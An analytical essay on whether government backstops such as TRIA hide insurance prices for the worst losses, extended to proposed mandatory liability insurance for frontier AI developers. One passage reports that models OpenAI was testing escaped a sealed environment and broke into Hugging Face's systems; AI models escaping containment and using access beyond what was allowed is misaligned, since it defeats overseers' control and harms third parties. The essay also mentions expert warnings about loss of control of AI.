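Insurers provided terrorism cover at no extra charge before September 11, 2001, but began refusing it afterward. Reinsurers wrote terrorism exclusions into their contracts, most of which came up for renewal in January 2002, and insurers who had lost their reinsurance wanted to exclude terrorism too. By early 2002, 45 states allowed them to do so in most commercial policies. Terrorism cover had become difficult to find at nearly any price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

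Chicago's O'Hare and Midway airports are a useful exception because they had a separate policy for war and terrorism liability, which was priced both before and after the attacks. Walter Knorr, the city's chief financial officer, gave the figures to a Senate committee (*Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*, 2001).

| War and terrorism liability cover for Chicago's airports | Before the attacks | October 2001 |
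|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | $125,000 | $6.95 million |
| Amount of cover | $750 million | $150 million |
| Price per $1 million of cover | $167 | $46,333 |
| Yearly chance of a total loss, if the premium included no loading | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 22 |

The price per dollar of cover rose 278-fold. Part of that increase comes from comparing different layers, since the first $150 million of a policy costs more per dollar than the next $600 million. The old policy's first $150 million must have cost between a fifth and all of the $125,000 premium, so the price for the same layer rose between 56-fold and 278-fold.

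### Why the new price was not a clean reading either

Probably no one thought the chance was 1 in 22. At that risk, twenty large airports would together have averaged almost one $150 million attack a year. Most of the new price must have been loading.

One reason for the loading is that insurers had just lost a lot of money. An insurer needs capital behind every policy it sells, so a large loss reduces the amount of cover it can offer, and buyers bid up the price of what remains. Raising new capital is slow and expensive then because investors can't easily tell how many more claims are coming. Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, describe this as a recurring cycle in commercial insurance, and their data show that prices were already rising in 2000, the year before the attacks.

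The price of cover for risks other than terrorism gives some idea of how strong this effect was, because the attacks had not made fires or storms more likely. San Francisco's Golden Gate Park paid $500,000 for $125 million of such cover in 2001, and $1.1 million for only $25 million in 2002, according to *Terrorism Risk Coverage in the Post-9/11 Era* (Michel-Kerjan and Pedell, 2005). By the same reasoning as for O'Hare, the price of the first $25 million rose between 2.2-fold and 11-fold.

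Even so, insurers did not charge everyone the same. Williams (2001) reported offers to another airport that same month totaling $875,950 for $150 million of war and terrorism cover, about an eighth of Chicago's price. Perhaps insurers considered O'Hare a much more likely target, or the lower quotes came from companies with more capital to spare. Knorr thought insurers could not assess the risk at all, though he said this while asking the Senate for federal help.

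O'Hare's two prices are therefore poor evidence about the risk of terrorism. They also apply only to the first few hundred million dollars of loss, a tiny fraction of what September 11 cost insurers.

### Signs of a recovery

TRIA was enacted fourteen months after the attacks, and the private market may have been recovering by then. Brown and colleagues find that increases in commercial insurance prices had begun to slow sharply by the third quarter of 2002, and report that some terrorism cover had become available again. One critic of the insurers' case told Fox News that 70% of policies expiring since January had been renewed, including those on skyscrapers and sports arenas in New York and Washington. The insurance industry replied that owners of prominent buildings still faced high premiums and might be refused cover.

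Natural disasters provide a precedent. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 cost insurers about $20 billion and $17 billion, far more than they had expected. Reinsurance prices rose, new capital came in, and specialist firms built computer models of storms and earthquakes. Prices eventually fell without a federal programme. But Brown and colleagues also note that private reinsurance remained thin for the very largest catastrophes. If the same had happened with terrorism, insurers would have come to price more of the distribution of losses, but still not the far end of the tail.

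Airline insurance went through a longer version of this. After the attacks the federal government sold airlines war-risk cover from the first dollar of loss, at premiums based on what such cover had cost beforehand. Most US airlines bought it until 2014, when many moved to private insurers, whose capacity had grown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance*. It seems that cheap public cover kept private insurers out of much of this market for over a decade without destroying their ability to return. (The expanded federal programme was due to end that September, so some airlines may have moved because they expected to lose it.)

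### Does free public cover crowd out private pricing?

Economists who think TRIA suppresses prices point out that a private reinsurer has to charge at least its expected payout, while the Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance. Brown and colleagues predicted that private terrorism reinsurance would not return while the programme lasted. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell agreed that reinsurers could not compete with free cover, and expected them to cover only the losses that TRIA leaves with insurers.

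The second prediction has held up better. The Treasury put total private terrorism reinsurance capacity at $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014. Insurers have since reported buying roughly ten times as much, although the two figures come from different methods. The added reinsurance covers only the insurers' own share of losses, and nobody sells reinsurance for the Treasury's 80%. The reinsurers' trade association told the Federal Insurance Office that its members' participation depends on the programme, because the programme limits their exposure to the tail. Reinsurers have an interest in keeping the programme, but their purchases and sales are consistent with that claim.

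Free reinsurance may also affect how insurers choose and price the risks they keep. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) compares how widely insurers spread their risks in terrorism insurance and in ordinary property insurance, where the government plays no part. It uses data on individual policies bought by hundreds of companies. Insurers were much less diversified in terrorism insurance, which Michel-Kerjan and Raschky interpret as tentative evidence of moral hazard caused by TRIA.

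A calculation shows why TRIA could have this effect. Suppose an insurer with a $100 million deductible covers two buildings worth $300 million each. If the buildings are in different cities, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being destroyed by an attack. If they are side by side, one attack with the same probability would destroy both.

| Insurer's expected payout per year | Without TRIA | Under TRIA's current terms |
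|---|---|---|
| Buildings in different cities | $60,000 | $28,000 |
| Buildings side by side | $60,000 | $20,000 |

Without TRIA the expected payouts are equal, but the insurer would want a higher premium for neighbouring buildings because a single attack could cost it $600 million. Under TRIA it pays $200 million in that attack, compared with $140 million in each of the two separate ones, so concentration saves it money. An insurer following these incentives would stop charging extra for concentration, one of the main causes of catastrophic losses. However, buyers of terrorism cover may be more concentrated in a few cities than buyers of fire insurance, which could also explain the study's comparison.

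### The stock market's verdict on TRIA

Brown and colleagues took a different approach and asked whether investors thought the programme would help the companies it was meant for. They chose 13 events between October 2001 and November 2002 that changed the chances of a federal programme, from the first proposals to the President's signature. For each stock i on day t, they estimated

Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ + Σₐ γᵢₐDₐₜ + εᵢₜ

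Here Rₘₜ is the market's return, βᵢ is the stock's usual sensitivity to it, and Dₐₜ equals 1 on one day near the event and 0 on all others. The coefficient γᵢₐ is therefore the part of that day's return not explained by the market's return. Adding these coefficients over the days around an event, and averaging across an industry, gives the event's estimated effect.

In the eleven trading days around the Senate's final vote on TRIA, property and casualty insurers lost 2.95% of their value, life insurers 4.68%, and insurance agents and brokers 5.03%. Banks, transport companies and real estate investment trusts also fell. Banks and real estate investment trusts had risen when negotiations over the programme collapsed in December 2001, although supporters had said these industries needed it.

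Brown and colleagues suggest that investors expected TRIA to keep a better private market from developing. The fall in brokers' shares fits this explanation, because brokers earn commission on premiums and bear none of the losses. But TRIA had another drawback for insurers, who lost the option of refusing to cover terrorism. A bigger problem for the study is that life insurers lost more than property insurers did, even though TRIA did not cover them and they should have served as a control group. Something else may have been depressing insurance shares that month. Even on the most favourable reading, the study is about the value of a private market for terrorism insurance in general, and it can't show whether that market would have priced a $100 billion attack.

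### France, Germany and the United States

Michel-Kerjan and Pedell's comparison suggests that premiums are less informative in countries where the government charges for its share, the opposite of what we would expect if free reinsurance were the main obstacle to pricing. All three programmes in the table began within about fourteen months of the attacks, and the terms shown are from 2004.

| | France | Germany | United States |
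|---|---|---|---|
| Must businesses have cover? | Yes | No | No, but insurers must offer it |
| Government's share | Everything above €2 billion | Losses from €2 billion to €10 billion | 90% of each insurer's losses above its deductible |
| Government's charge | About 10% of premiums | About 9% of premiums in the first year | None in advance |
| What determines the price | Sum insured | Sum insured and the maximum payout chosen | Each insurer's own rates, under state regulation |

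The French pool charged insurers between 6% and 18% of a policy's property premium for most risks. The percentage was the same for a Paris landmark as for a rural warehouse with the same sum insured. Germany's scheme also did not vary prices by location or industry, and it gave no discounts for better security. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell observe that firms that model terrorism risk had little work in France because prices were flat. Those firms operated mainly in the United States, where insurers received their reinsurance free but had to set their own price for each building.

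American insurers could not set their prices freely, however. In late 2002 an industry body used one modelling firm's estimates to propose expected losses of about $1,000 a year per $1 million of property in the riskiest parts of New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Washington. Some state regulators feared that such rates would drive businesses out, and after negotiations the highest figure in any city was $300. The figure for the lowest-risk areas was $10. State regulators, rather than the federal backstop, suppressed this price signal.

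In *How Does the Corporate World Cope with Mega-Terrorism?*, Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2006) found that the average American company with cover under TRIA paid less than half as much as a German company with roughly similar cover. They wondered whether American insurers were charging far too little. Free federal reinsurance probably accounts for some of the gap. But only about 2.5% of eligible German firms had bought cover by 2004, and because the German price ignored location, these may have been the firms with most to fear. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell acknowledge that nobody knows the right price, so we cannot tell from the gap alone which country was closer to it.

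### Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks

Unconventional weapons are the hardest case for premise 3. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell cite an estimate that a small nuclear bomb in the port of Long Beach, California, would have direct costs of more than $1 trillion. By comparison, a large truck bomb at a skyscraper might cost insurers up to $15 billion.

TRIA reinsures losses from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks on the same terms as losses from other attacks if the policy covers them, but many insurers exclude them. The law permits this as long as the policy excludes such contamination whatever its cause, including accidents. The Federal Insurance Office finds that insurers of every type provide some cover voluntarily, and that captives and foreign insurers do so in a larger share of their policies than ordinary American insurers. Captives also buy much of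 the little private reinsurance available for such attacks on property.

The price is still missing even with a backstop in place, so it is difficult to blame the backstop. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told the Treasury that the problem extends beyond terrorism and that the private market cannot solve it. The insurance broker Marsh was more optimistic, reporting that several insurers now sell separate policies for unconventional attacks. But it also said that what reinsurance exists for these policies depends on TRIA staying in its current form. If both are right, abolishing TRIA would leave even fewer prices for the worst attacks.

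France's experience suggests the same. Its pool covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on businesses, with an unlimited government guarantee above the private layers. Germany capped its guarantee at €10 billion, and its scheme excluded nuclear risks and biological and chemical contamination. The scheme with the larger backstop offered broader cover, although France's flat premium did not show which buildings were at risk.

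Workers' compensation insurers can't exclude these attacks. A 2004 study by the consulting firm Towers Perrin estimated that an anthrax attack on New York could cost them $90 billion, yet they have kept selling the insurance. A legal obligation can evidently keep private insurers exposed to a risk they would otherwise exclude, at least with a federal programme behind them.

### The implicit backstop

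So far the comparison has been between a federal programme and no government help at all, but the second may not be a realistic option. After September 11 the government rescued the airlines, and it would be under great pressure to help the uninsured victims of another attack. In what economists call the Samaritan's dilemma, a government that cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster gives people less reason to insure beforehand. Trout calls the resulting distortion "charity hazard".

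Expecting a government rescue can keep a market price from forming, even if no statute promises one. Suppose a building worth $100 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed each year, so a fair premium would be $100,000 a year. If the owner expects the government to pay 60% of any uninsured loss, going without insurance costs only $40,000 a year on average, and even a fair premium looks expensive. The owner declines to buy, and an outsider who sees no insurance sold may conclude that nobody can price the risk. Insurers who expect to be rescued themselves have a similar reason to ignore losses larger than their capital.

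It is unclear how much the expectation of a government bailout discourages businesses from buying insurance. In a 2003 survey of 100 businesses in the New York area, 66% of those without terrorism cover said they had not bought it because they did not see themselves as a target, and 17% because of the cost. This suggests that few went without cover mainly because they expected a bailout, though businesses might not admit to relying on one.

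A formal programme can shrink the implicit one. Brown and colleagues suggest that TRIA may have lowered investors' expectations of open-ended federal aid by defining what the government would pay, which could also help explain why share prices fell. A fixed limit on private losses may also attract private money below it. The share of large American companies with terrorism cover rose from less than a quarter just after TRIA to about 60% by 2005, according to Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, though some of that growth would presumably have happened anyway as insurers rebuilt their capital. In France the private layers doubled to €2 billion between 2002 and 2004. But in Germany so few firms bought cover that the scheme cut the layer placed with international reinsurers from €1.5 billion to €0.5 billion.

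### Telling a suppressed signal from a missing one

TRIA probably hides some prices that a private market would have produced for terrorism losses. Insurers were starting to cover conventional attacks again before TRIA, and reinsurers now accept part of the insurers' share. For attacks with unconventional weapons, insurers would probably not have set a price, since the evidence that they would have is very weak.

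The most direct test is to withdraw the government from one layer and see what replaces it. Congress has done this gradually by raising insurers' deductible, and insurers kept selling the cover. But some insurers added cancellation clauses before past expiry dates, which suggests that they planned to withdraw rather than raise their prices. These clauses are evidence only about the first months without a programme, though, and after 2001 the market took about a year to show signs of recovery.

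To help tell whether insurers or buyers are reluctant, a regulator could ask insurers what they would charge for coverage limits far above those that businesses now buy. If insurers quoted a price and nobody paid it, the buyers would be the reluctant ones, perhaps because they are judgment-proof or expect a rescue. If no insurer quoted a price, removing the backstop probably wouldn't lead any to do so.

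The Treasury could also compare the prices of standalone terrorism policies inside and outside the federal programme for similar buildings, if it collected the policies' limits and locations. If insurers price losses above their deductibles carefully, the policies outside the programme should cost up to five times as much, and the difference would measure how much of the price of the risk is missing from premiums because of the backstop. If the prices were about the same, insurers probably don't price those losses even without a backstop.

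## What premiums would reveal under mandatory AI insurance

Premise 4 of the argument about backstops is that mandatory AI insurance would need a backstop, and the conclusion is that its premiums would therefore reveal little about the worst outcomes. Federal law does not require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so the evidence comes from the coverage they can already buy and from proposals for a mandate.

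### The AI insurance market in 2026

In April 2026 The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies. By September more than 60 insurance groups had made such requests, according to CSIS. One insurer's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint. Insurers may not use every approved exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

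A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses, but their limits are low. Armilla offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That amount may have changed since, but it was small compared with the $1.5 billion cost of Anthropic's settlement of a single copyright case.

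EconoFact notes that developers that cannot buy enough cover have considered setting aside investors' money instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored insuring themselves through captive insurers, which they would own. A developer that pays a premium to its own captive gets no outside opinion of the risk.

Insurers worry most about one mistake reaching many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an AI provider's error that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. If 10,000 businesses each lost $5 million, the total would be $50 billion, and Trout and colleagues consider losses above that level all but uninsurable. They therefore advise insurers who cover AI agents to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. Three such companies account for over 80% of deployments.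 If insurers follow this advice, the premiums ordinary businesses pay for AI cover will not reflect the risk of the failure most likely to hit all of them together.

Some experts expect the shortage to pass. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they first build shared incident databases, standards and catastrophe models. But they also think AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities are improving faster than their reliability.

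### Proposals for a mandate or a backstop

In December 2025, Trout proposed the most specific mandate. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named kinds of catastrophe. Each developer would need a policy limit of about $2 billion or more, and could not use a captive insurer to meet the requirement. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear utilities did. If they did not, the government could require insurers to form a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells cover the ordinary market does not offer.

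In July 2026, Trout and colleagues sketched a larger scheme in which private money would cover losses up to a limit and the government would cover the excess. The private money might come from insurers, a mutual owned by developers and investors in catastrophe bonds. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency or a contribution to the cost.

CSIS published a similar plan in September. Each developer would carry a first layer of losses, the industry would fund a second through retrospective premiums, and the government would stand behind both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but hold it back until regulators have collected data on AI incidents and worked out which losses really are uninsurable. It credits Trout and colleagues with suggesting about $500 million for the first AI layer and tens of billions for the second. In their report, though, the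 figures of $500 million and $13 billion describe nuclear insurance, and the diagram of AI layers is only illustrative. Neither proposal offers a worked-out size for the AI layers. (Both also describe Price-Anderson as having a government layer on top, which large reactors lost in 1982.)

| Proposal | Who bears the private layers | Who bears losses above them |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate | A developers' mutual or a pool of insurers, up to about $2 billion | The developer until its assets run out, then victims |
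| Trout and colleagues | Insurers, a developers' mutual and bond investors | The government |
| CSIS | Each developer, then all developers through retrospective premiums | The government |

Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also takes Price-Anderson as a model and adds a method for setting prices. Henson's examples include self-driving vehicles and software that assesses medical risks. Most accidents with these would be far smaller than a reactor meltdown, so Henson's case for government support rests mainly on how unpredictable the losses are. If that is right, the government would be supporting coverage for risks that insurers cannot reliably price.

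Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting one part of TRIA for AI, an annual exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost. Their proposal would not move any losses to the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. An AI version would supply estimates of the size of catastrophic losses, which premiums for capped policies leave out, but not of their probability. Insurers would also lose nothing if their estimates were wrong.

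Several of these authors have ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. Two research organisations funded Trout's mandate paper, and AIUC did not. Insurers would still gain from a mandate, which guarantees them customers, and from a backstop, which limits their losses. Trout's co-authors on the July report include staff of AIUC, Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, along with researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which would benefit if taxpayers bore the largest losses. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends such verification. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason for caution about claims that private insurers cannot supply more cover.

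### Congress and AI liability

No bill in Congress appears to offer AI developers a federal backstop or require them to buy insurance. The proposals mainly concern safety rules and liability. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would make large developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, whose text the Senate Judiciary Committee has published, would treat AI systems as products for liability purposes.

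In October Trahan released a second draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The Trump administration also favours liability over new safety rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) points out that there are few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful a developer has to be. A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes, so an AI premium partly reflects the insurer's forecast of what courts and legislatures will do. Passing the CLAIM Act would probably raise premiums even if AI systems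 became no more dangerous.

### Would a mandate need a backstop?

A small mandate would not need a backstop. Trout expects that several insurers would compete for the business if the law required only about $100 million of coverage and let them exclude catastrophes.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that the market could provide a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover per developer. Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. OpenAI's reported $300 million in cover is consistent with this. The conversations are still thin evidence, because Trout does not say how many insurers took part, and none of them was responding to an actual mandate. A guaranteed set of customers might draw in more capital, as Trout also expects.

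A $2 billion mandate therefore requires more coverage than the ordinary market would sell today. It could still work without taxpayers' money if developers insured one another, for example if five of them formed a mutual and agreed to share each loss equally.

| Loss | Cost to each of five developers |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | $400 million |
| $50 billion | $10 billion |
| $500 billion | $100 billion |

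Large technology companies could pay the first amount. Nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement for about $15 billion, but it is spread over 95 reactors, at no more than $166 million each. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to cover the same total.

A mutual would also be weakest when its members needed it. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause investors to lose confidence in the whole industry, so the four developers that had done nothing wrong might struggle to raise money just when they had to pay for the fifth. Developers' promises to cover each other are probably not credible for losses in the hundreds of billions. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the state often has to act as reinsurer of last resort when catastrophes exceed what private insurers will cover, but doubts whether taxpayers should underwrite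 a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good.

So premise 4 is false for a mandate of $100 million, probably false for one of $2 billion, and probably true for one meant to cover the worst outcomes in full. A mandate could also lead to a backstop through political pressure. If Congress required more cover than anyone would sell, developers would have to stop work until someone supplied it, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory. Congress might then supply it, as it did when it gave utilities an indemnity after they refused to build reactors without protection in the 1950s.

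However, the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on premise 4. Trout's mandate has no backstop, but its policies would still cover losses only up to about $2 billion, so their premiums wouldn't reflect losses above that amount.

### Reading a $24 million premium

A frontier developer that bought $300 million of catastrophe cover at 8% of the limit, the middle of the 6% to 10% range that insurers gave Trout, would pay $24 million a year. If that premium included no loading and every covered accident used up the whole limit, it would imply an 8% yearly chance of such an accident, or about one every 12 years.

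If the 8% price equaled the annual chance of a loss, five developers paying that rate would together cause a loss about every two and a half years. Insurers who believed that would probably refuse the business, so much of the $24 million must be loading. Under the two-thirds pricing rule used earlier, an insurer charging 8% would put the chance at 2.3%, or about 1 in 44.

Legal uncertainty can also make premiums understate the chance of an accident. If the insurer expects courts to hold the developer liable for only half of the accidents it causes, an 8% chance of a claim corresponds to a 16% chance of an accident. Contracts keep other losses out of the premium by limiting the developer's liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a customer pays $200,000 a year and an AI agent destroys records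 worth $50 million. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 under the contract, and its liability premium would not reflect the other $49.8 million.

Even an outsider who knew the loading and the law exactly could not tell from the premium how large the accidents might be. In each row of the table, the insurer of a $300 million policy expects to pay $24 million a year. The last column shows what it would expect to pay under the $2 billion limit Trout proposes.

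| Yearly chance of each loss | Expected harm ($ million a year) | Expected payout, $300 million limit ($ million) | Expected payout, $2 billion limit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $30 million | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 8% chance of $300 million | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 7.9% chance of $300 million and 0.1% chance of $500 billion | 524 | 24 | 25.7 |
| 8% chance of $2 billion | 160 | 24 | 160 |
| 8% chance of $500 billion | 40,000 | 24 | 160 |

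The higher limit would usefully separate developers that are likely to cause multi-billion-dollar losses from those that are not, but it would do little to identify the developer in the third row. That developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, which multiplies its expected harm by 22 but adds only $1.7 million to the expected payout. Nobody would notice that difference, because insurers' quotes for a $300 million policy already range from $18 million to $30 million.

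Restricting the policy to catastrophes, as Trout suggests, would help more. If the $300 million accidents in the third row were ordinary lawsuits that the policy didn't cover, the expected payout on the $2 billion policy would be $2 million, all of it for the disaster. The premium would then be evidence about how likely a disaster is, though not about how large it would be. But at 8% of the limit, the premium would be $160 million, 80 times the expected payout, so an outsider would have to subtract almost all of it to estimate the likelihood of a disaster.

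How much a premium reveals also depends on who sells the insurance. Insurers in a compulsory pool can't refuse a developer they consider too dangerous, so they can express doubt only through the price, which regulators might hold down, as some did with terrorism rates. In a mutual, the developers would set their own prices. They know more about AI than any insurer does, and each would have a reason to watch the others, but all of them would benefit from publishing a low figure. A mutual that can collect more money after an accident also needs less in advance, so its annual premium may be a poor guide to the losses its members expect.

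### Can insurers tell developers apart?

Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who has written a history of cyber insurance, argue that insurers will probably fail to price AI risk in ways that make developers safer. Their main evidence is cyber insurance, where insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, but their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. If insurers could not judge how well an ordinary company protected its network, they are unlikely to be able to judge the safety of a frontier model. On this view, a backstop would destroy little information, because premiums would not have distinguished careful developers from careless ones.

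In Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, staff at AIUC concede that nobody yet has sophisticated models of the risks of frontier AI. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate the most capable models, partly because developers restrict access to them. It said insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Trout replies that crude prices can still be useful, because insurers can charge more for a larger company, a wider deployment or a riskier sector even if they ignore a developer's precautions. A developer that expands then pays a higher premium, which discourages reckless expansion. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that premiums will probably depend on these easily checked features. Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards, as cyber insurers now do with companies that let employees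 log in with only a password. That could make developers safer without making premiums more informative.

Trout's evidence that crude pricing works also comes from cyber insurance. In 2017, the year of the very damaging WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. They had evidently charged enough overall, and may have charged too much, because Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target and treats anything below 40% as a sign of overpricing. Because cyber policies exclude or sharply limit many catastrophic losses, as Trout acknowledges, the record is good evidence that insurers can price a whole market's ordinary losses but weak evidence that they can price catastrophic ones.

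Crude premiums would curb activity only to the extent that they included the cost of the harm it causes. Suppose the developer in the third row of the table doubled its operations, and both of its risks doubled too. Its expected harm would rise by $524 million a year, but the expected payout on a $300 million policy would rise by only $24 million. Trout describes developers as racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars, so an extra charge of $24 million a year would hardly slow them down, though one of $524 million might.

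The usual measures of a company's activity may also miss the most dangerous part of it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A premium based on customers or sales would not have reflected that testing. The computing power used in training might be a better measure, and in 2024 Trout suggested basing a federal indemnity fee on it.

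Insurers may become better at judging individual developers. Trout points out that insurers can attack an AI system to see how it fails, which is far cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction. A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These steps would improve estimates of how likely an accident is, but not of how far its cost might exceed the policy limit.

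### Safety spending under a high cap

Trout accepts that capping liability could weaken incentives, but argues that the effect should be small if the cap is high enough. Trout suggests that beyond some level of damage, developers and their insurers would not spend much more on safety even if they had to pay for larger losses. If so, a high cap would prevent outsiders from using premiums to estimate the risk of losses above it, but would not make developers much more careless.

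Whether this is right depends on what safety costs. Suppose a precaution costs c dollars a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp. If liability is capped at L and the disaster would exceed the cap, the precaution saves the developer Δp × L in expected liability. It is therefore worth buying only if

L > c / Δp

Developer B's containment system costs $5 million a year and removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a $500 billion accident. Dividing $5 million by 0.1% gives $5 billion, so B installs the system under any cap above $5 billion. Raising the cap from $10 billion to $100 billion would not change that decision, as Trout predicts.

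But if the only effective system costs $50 million a year, B won't install it unless the cap is above $50 billion. If it costs $400 million a year, the cap has to be above $400 billion. Either system would be worth its cost to society, because it would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. Trout's claim holds if the precautions that prevent the largest accidents are cheap, or if developers would take them anyway to prevent smaller ones. Trout offers no evidence that either condition holds for AI, and developers may need to spend a great deal to keep a highly capable system under control.

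The claim is safer when the cap is close to what the developer is worth, because the developer could not pay more than that anyway. A $2 billion cap would be far below the worth of the largest developers. (Trout's mandate sets how much insurance they must carry and does not itself cap what they owe.)

A cap can also affect whether a developer builds a system. Suppose B has no way to contain its system and expects a profit of $100 million a year before paying for any harm. With unlimited liability and enough assets to pay, B would expect to owe $509 million a year and would abandon the project. Under a $5 billion cap, it would expect to owe $14 million a year and would go ahead. Safety spending would be the same in both cases because B has no safety measures to spend money on. This is a problem for Trout's defence of crude premiums, which relies on those premiums discouraging dangerous activity.

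### Losses that destroy the payer

Insurers have no financial reason to charge for losses beyond what they could pay, as in the earlier example of an insurer with $10 billion. An AI disaster might also reduce the value of an insurer's investments, since technology companies make up so much of the stock market, and the insurer would then have even less to lose.

Premiums would not reflect a loss so large that no insurer could ever pay out on it. Trout and colleagues mention experts who warn that people could lose control of advanced AI systems and that this could, at worst, cause human extinction. Nobody would then be left to file a claim or pay one, so an insurer could sell unlimited cover against extinction at a very low premium without ever losing money on it.

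A higher risk of extinction would make ordinary liability insurance slightly cheaper. Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and a 1% yearly chance of an accident that uses it up, so the expected payout is $20 million a year. If there is also a separate 10% chance that AI kills everyone during the year, the expected payout falls by a tenth, to $18 million, because the insurer pays only if people survive. An outsider who compared the two premiums would wrongly conclude that the developer had become safer.

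A government backstop cannot supply the missing price, because the Treasury would not survive the catastrophe either. Removing the backstop or raising the policy limit would not help, because neither the backstop nor the limit causes the gap.

Whether a promise to cover a disaster can be priced depends on whether the party that made it would survive to pay, not on the size of the loss. A disaster that cost $10 trillion but left governments and courts working would bankrupt the insurers, but survivors would still have claims, and the government could pay some of them. A government promise to do so could in principle be priced. A promise to cover a much smaller disaster might be impossible to price if the disaster destroyed the company that had made it.

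Weil has suggested bringing some of these losses back into liability law by having courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose an AI system causes $100 million of damage, and a court finds that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of its causing $1 trillion. The court could add $1 billion, the expected loss from the disaster that didn't happen. If the policy covered such damages, the insurer would have to allow for them in the premium, which would then include a price for part of the tail risk. But the insurer would be forecasting courts' estimates of that risk, and it would never learn whether those estimates were right.

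## Backstops that keep a price on the worst losses

A backstop can be designed to put a price on losses above private policy limits. How useful that price is depends on who sets it and who loses money if it is wrong.

### Leaving insurers a share of every loss

When an insurer covers a fixed percentage of every loss, its premium reflects the risk of extreme losses up to the size at which it could no longer pay its share. An insurer with $10 billion reaches that point at a $50 billion loss if its share is 20%, and at a $500 billion loss if its share is 2%. A smaller private share can therefore put a price on larger disasters.

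The smaller share also gives the insurer less reason to study the risk. An insurer that overlooked developer B's 0.1% chance of a $500 billion accident would undercharge by $10 million a year with a 2% share, but by $100 million a year with a 20% share and enough money to pay it. An outsider would also have to multiply the premium by 50 instead of five to estimate B's expected harm, so a $1 million error in estimating the loading would become a $50 million error in estimating the harm.

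TRIA's co-payment above the deductible is a share of this kind. The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, recommends the same arrangement for a federal cyber reinsurance programme. Insurers would keep some of their own money at stake, but in a catastrophe they could lose no more than a fixed retention plus a fraction of the cover they had sold. They would also have to share anonymised incident data, which might be more useful than their premiums for estimating ordinary losses. But the programme would exclude acts of war, which FDD considers impossible to model, so some of the worst state-backed attacks would still have no price.

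### Charging in advance for federal cover

*Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that insurers do not consider the federal share of losses under TRIA when they price terrorism cover. The government could charge for its share so that those losses also carry a price.

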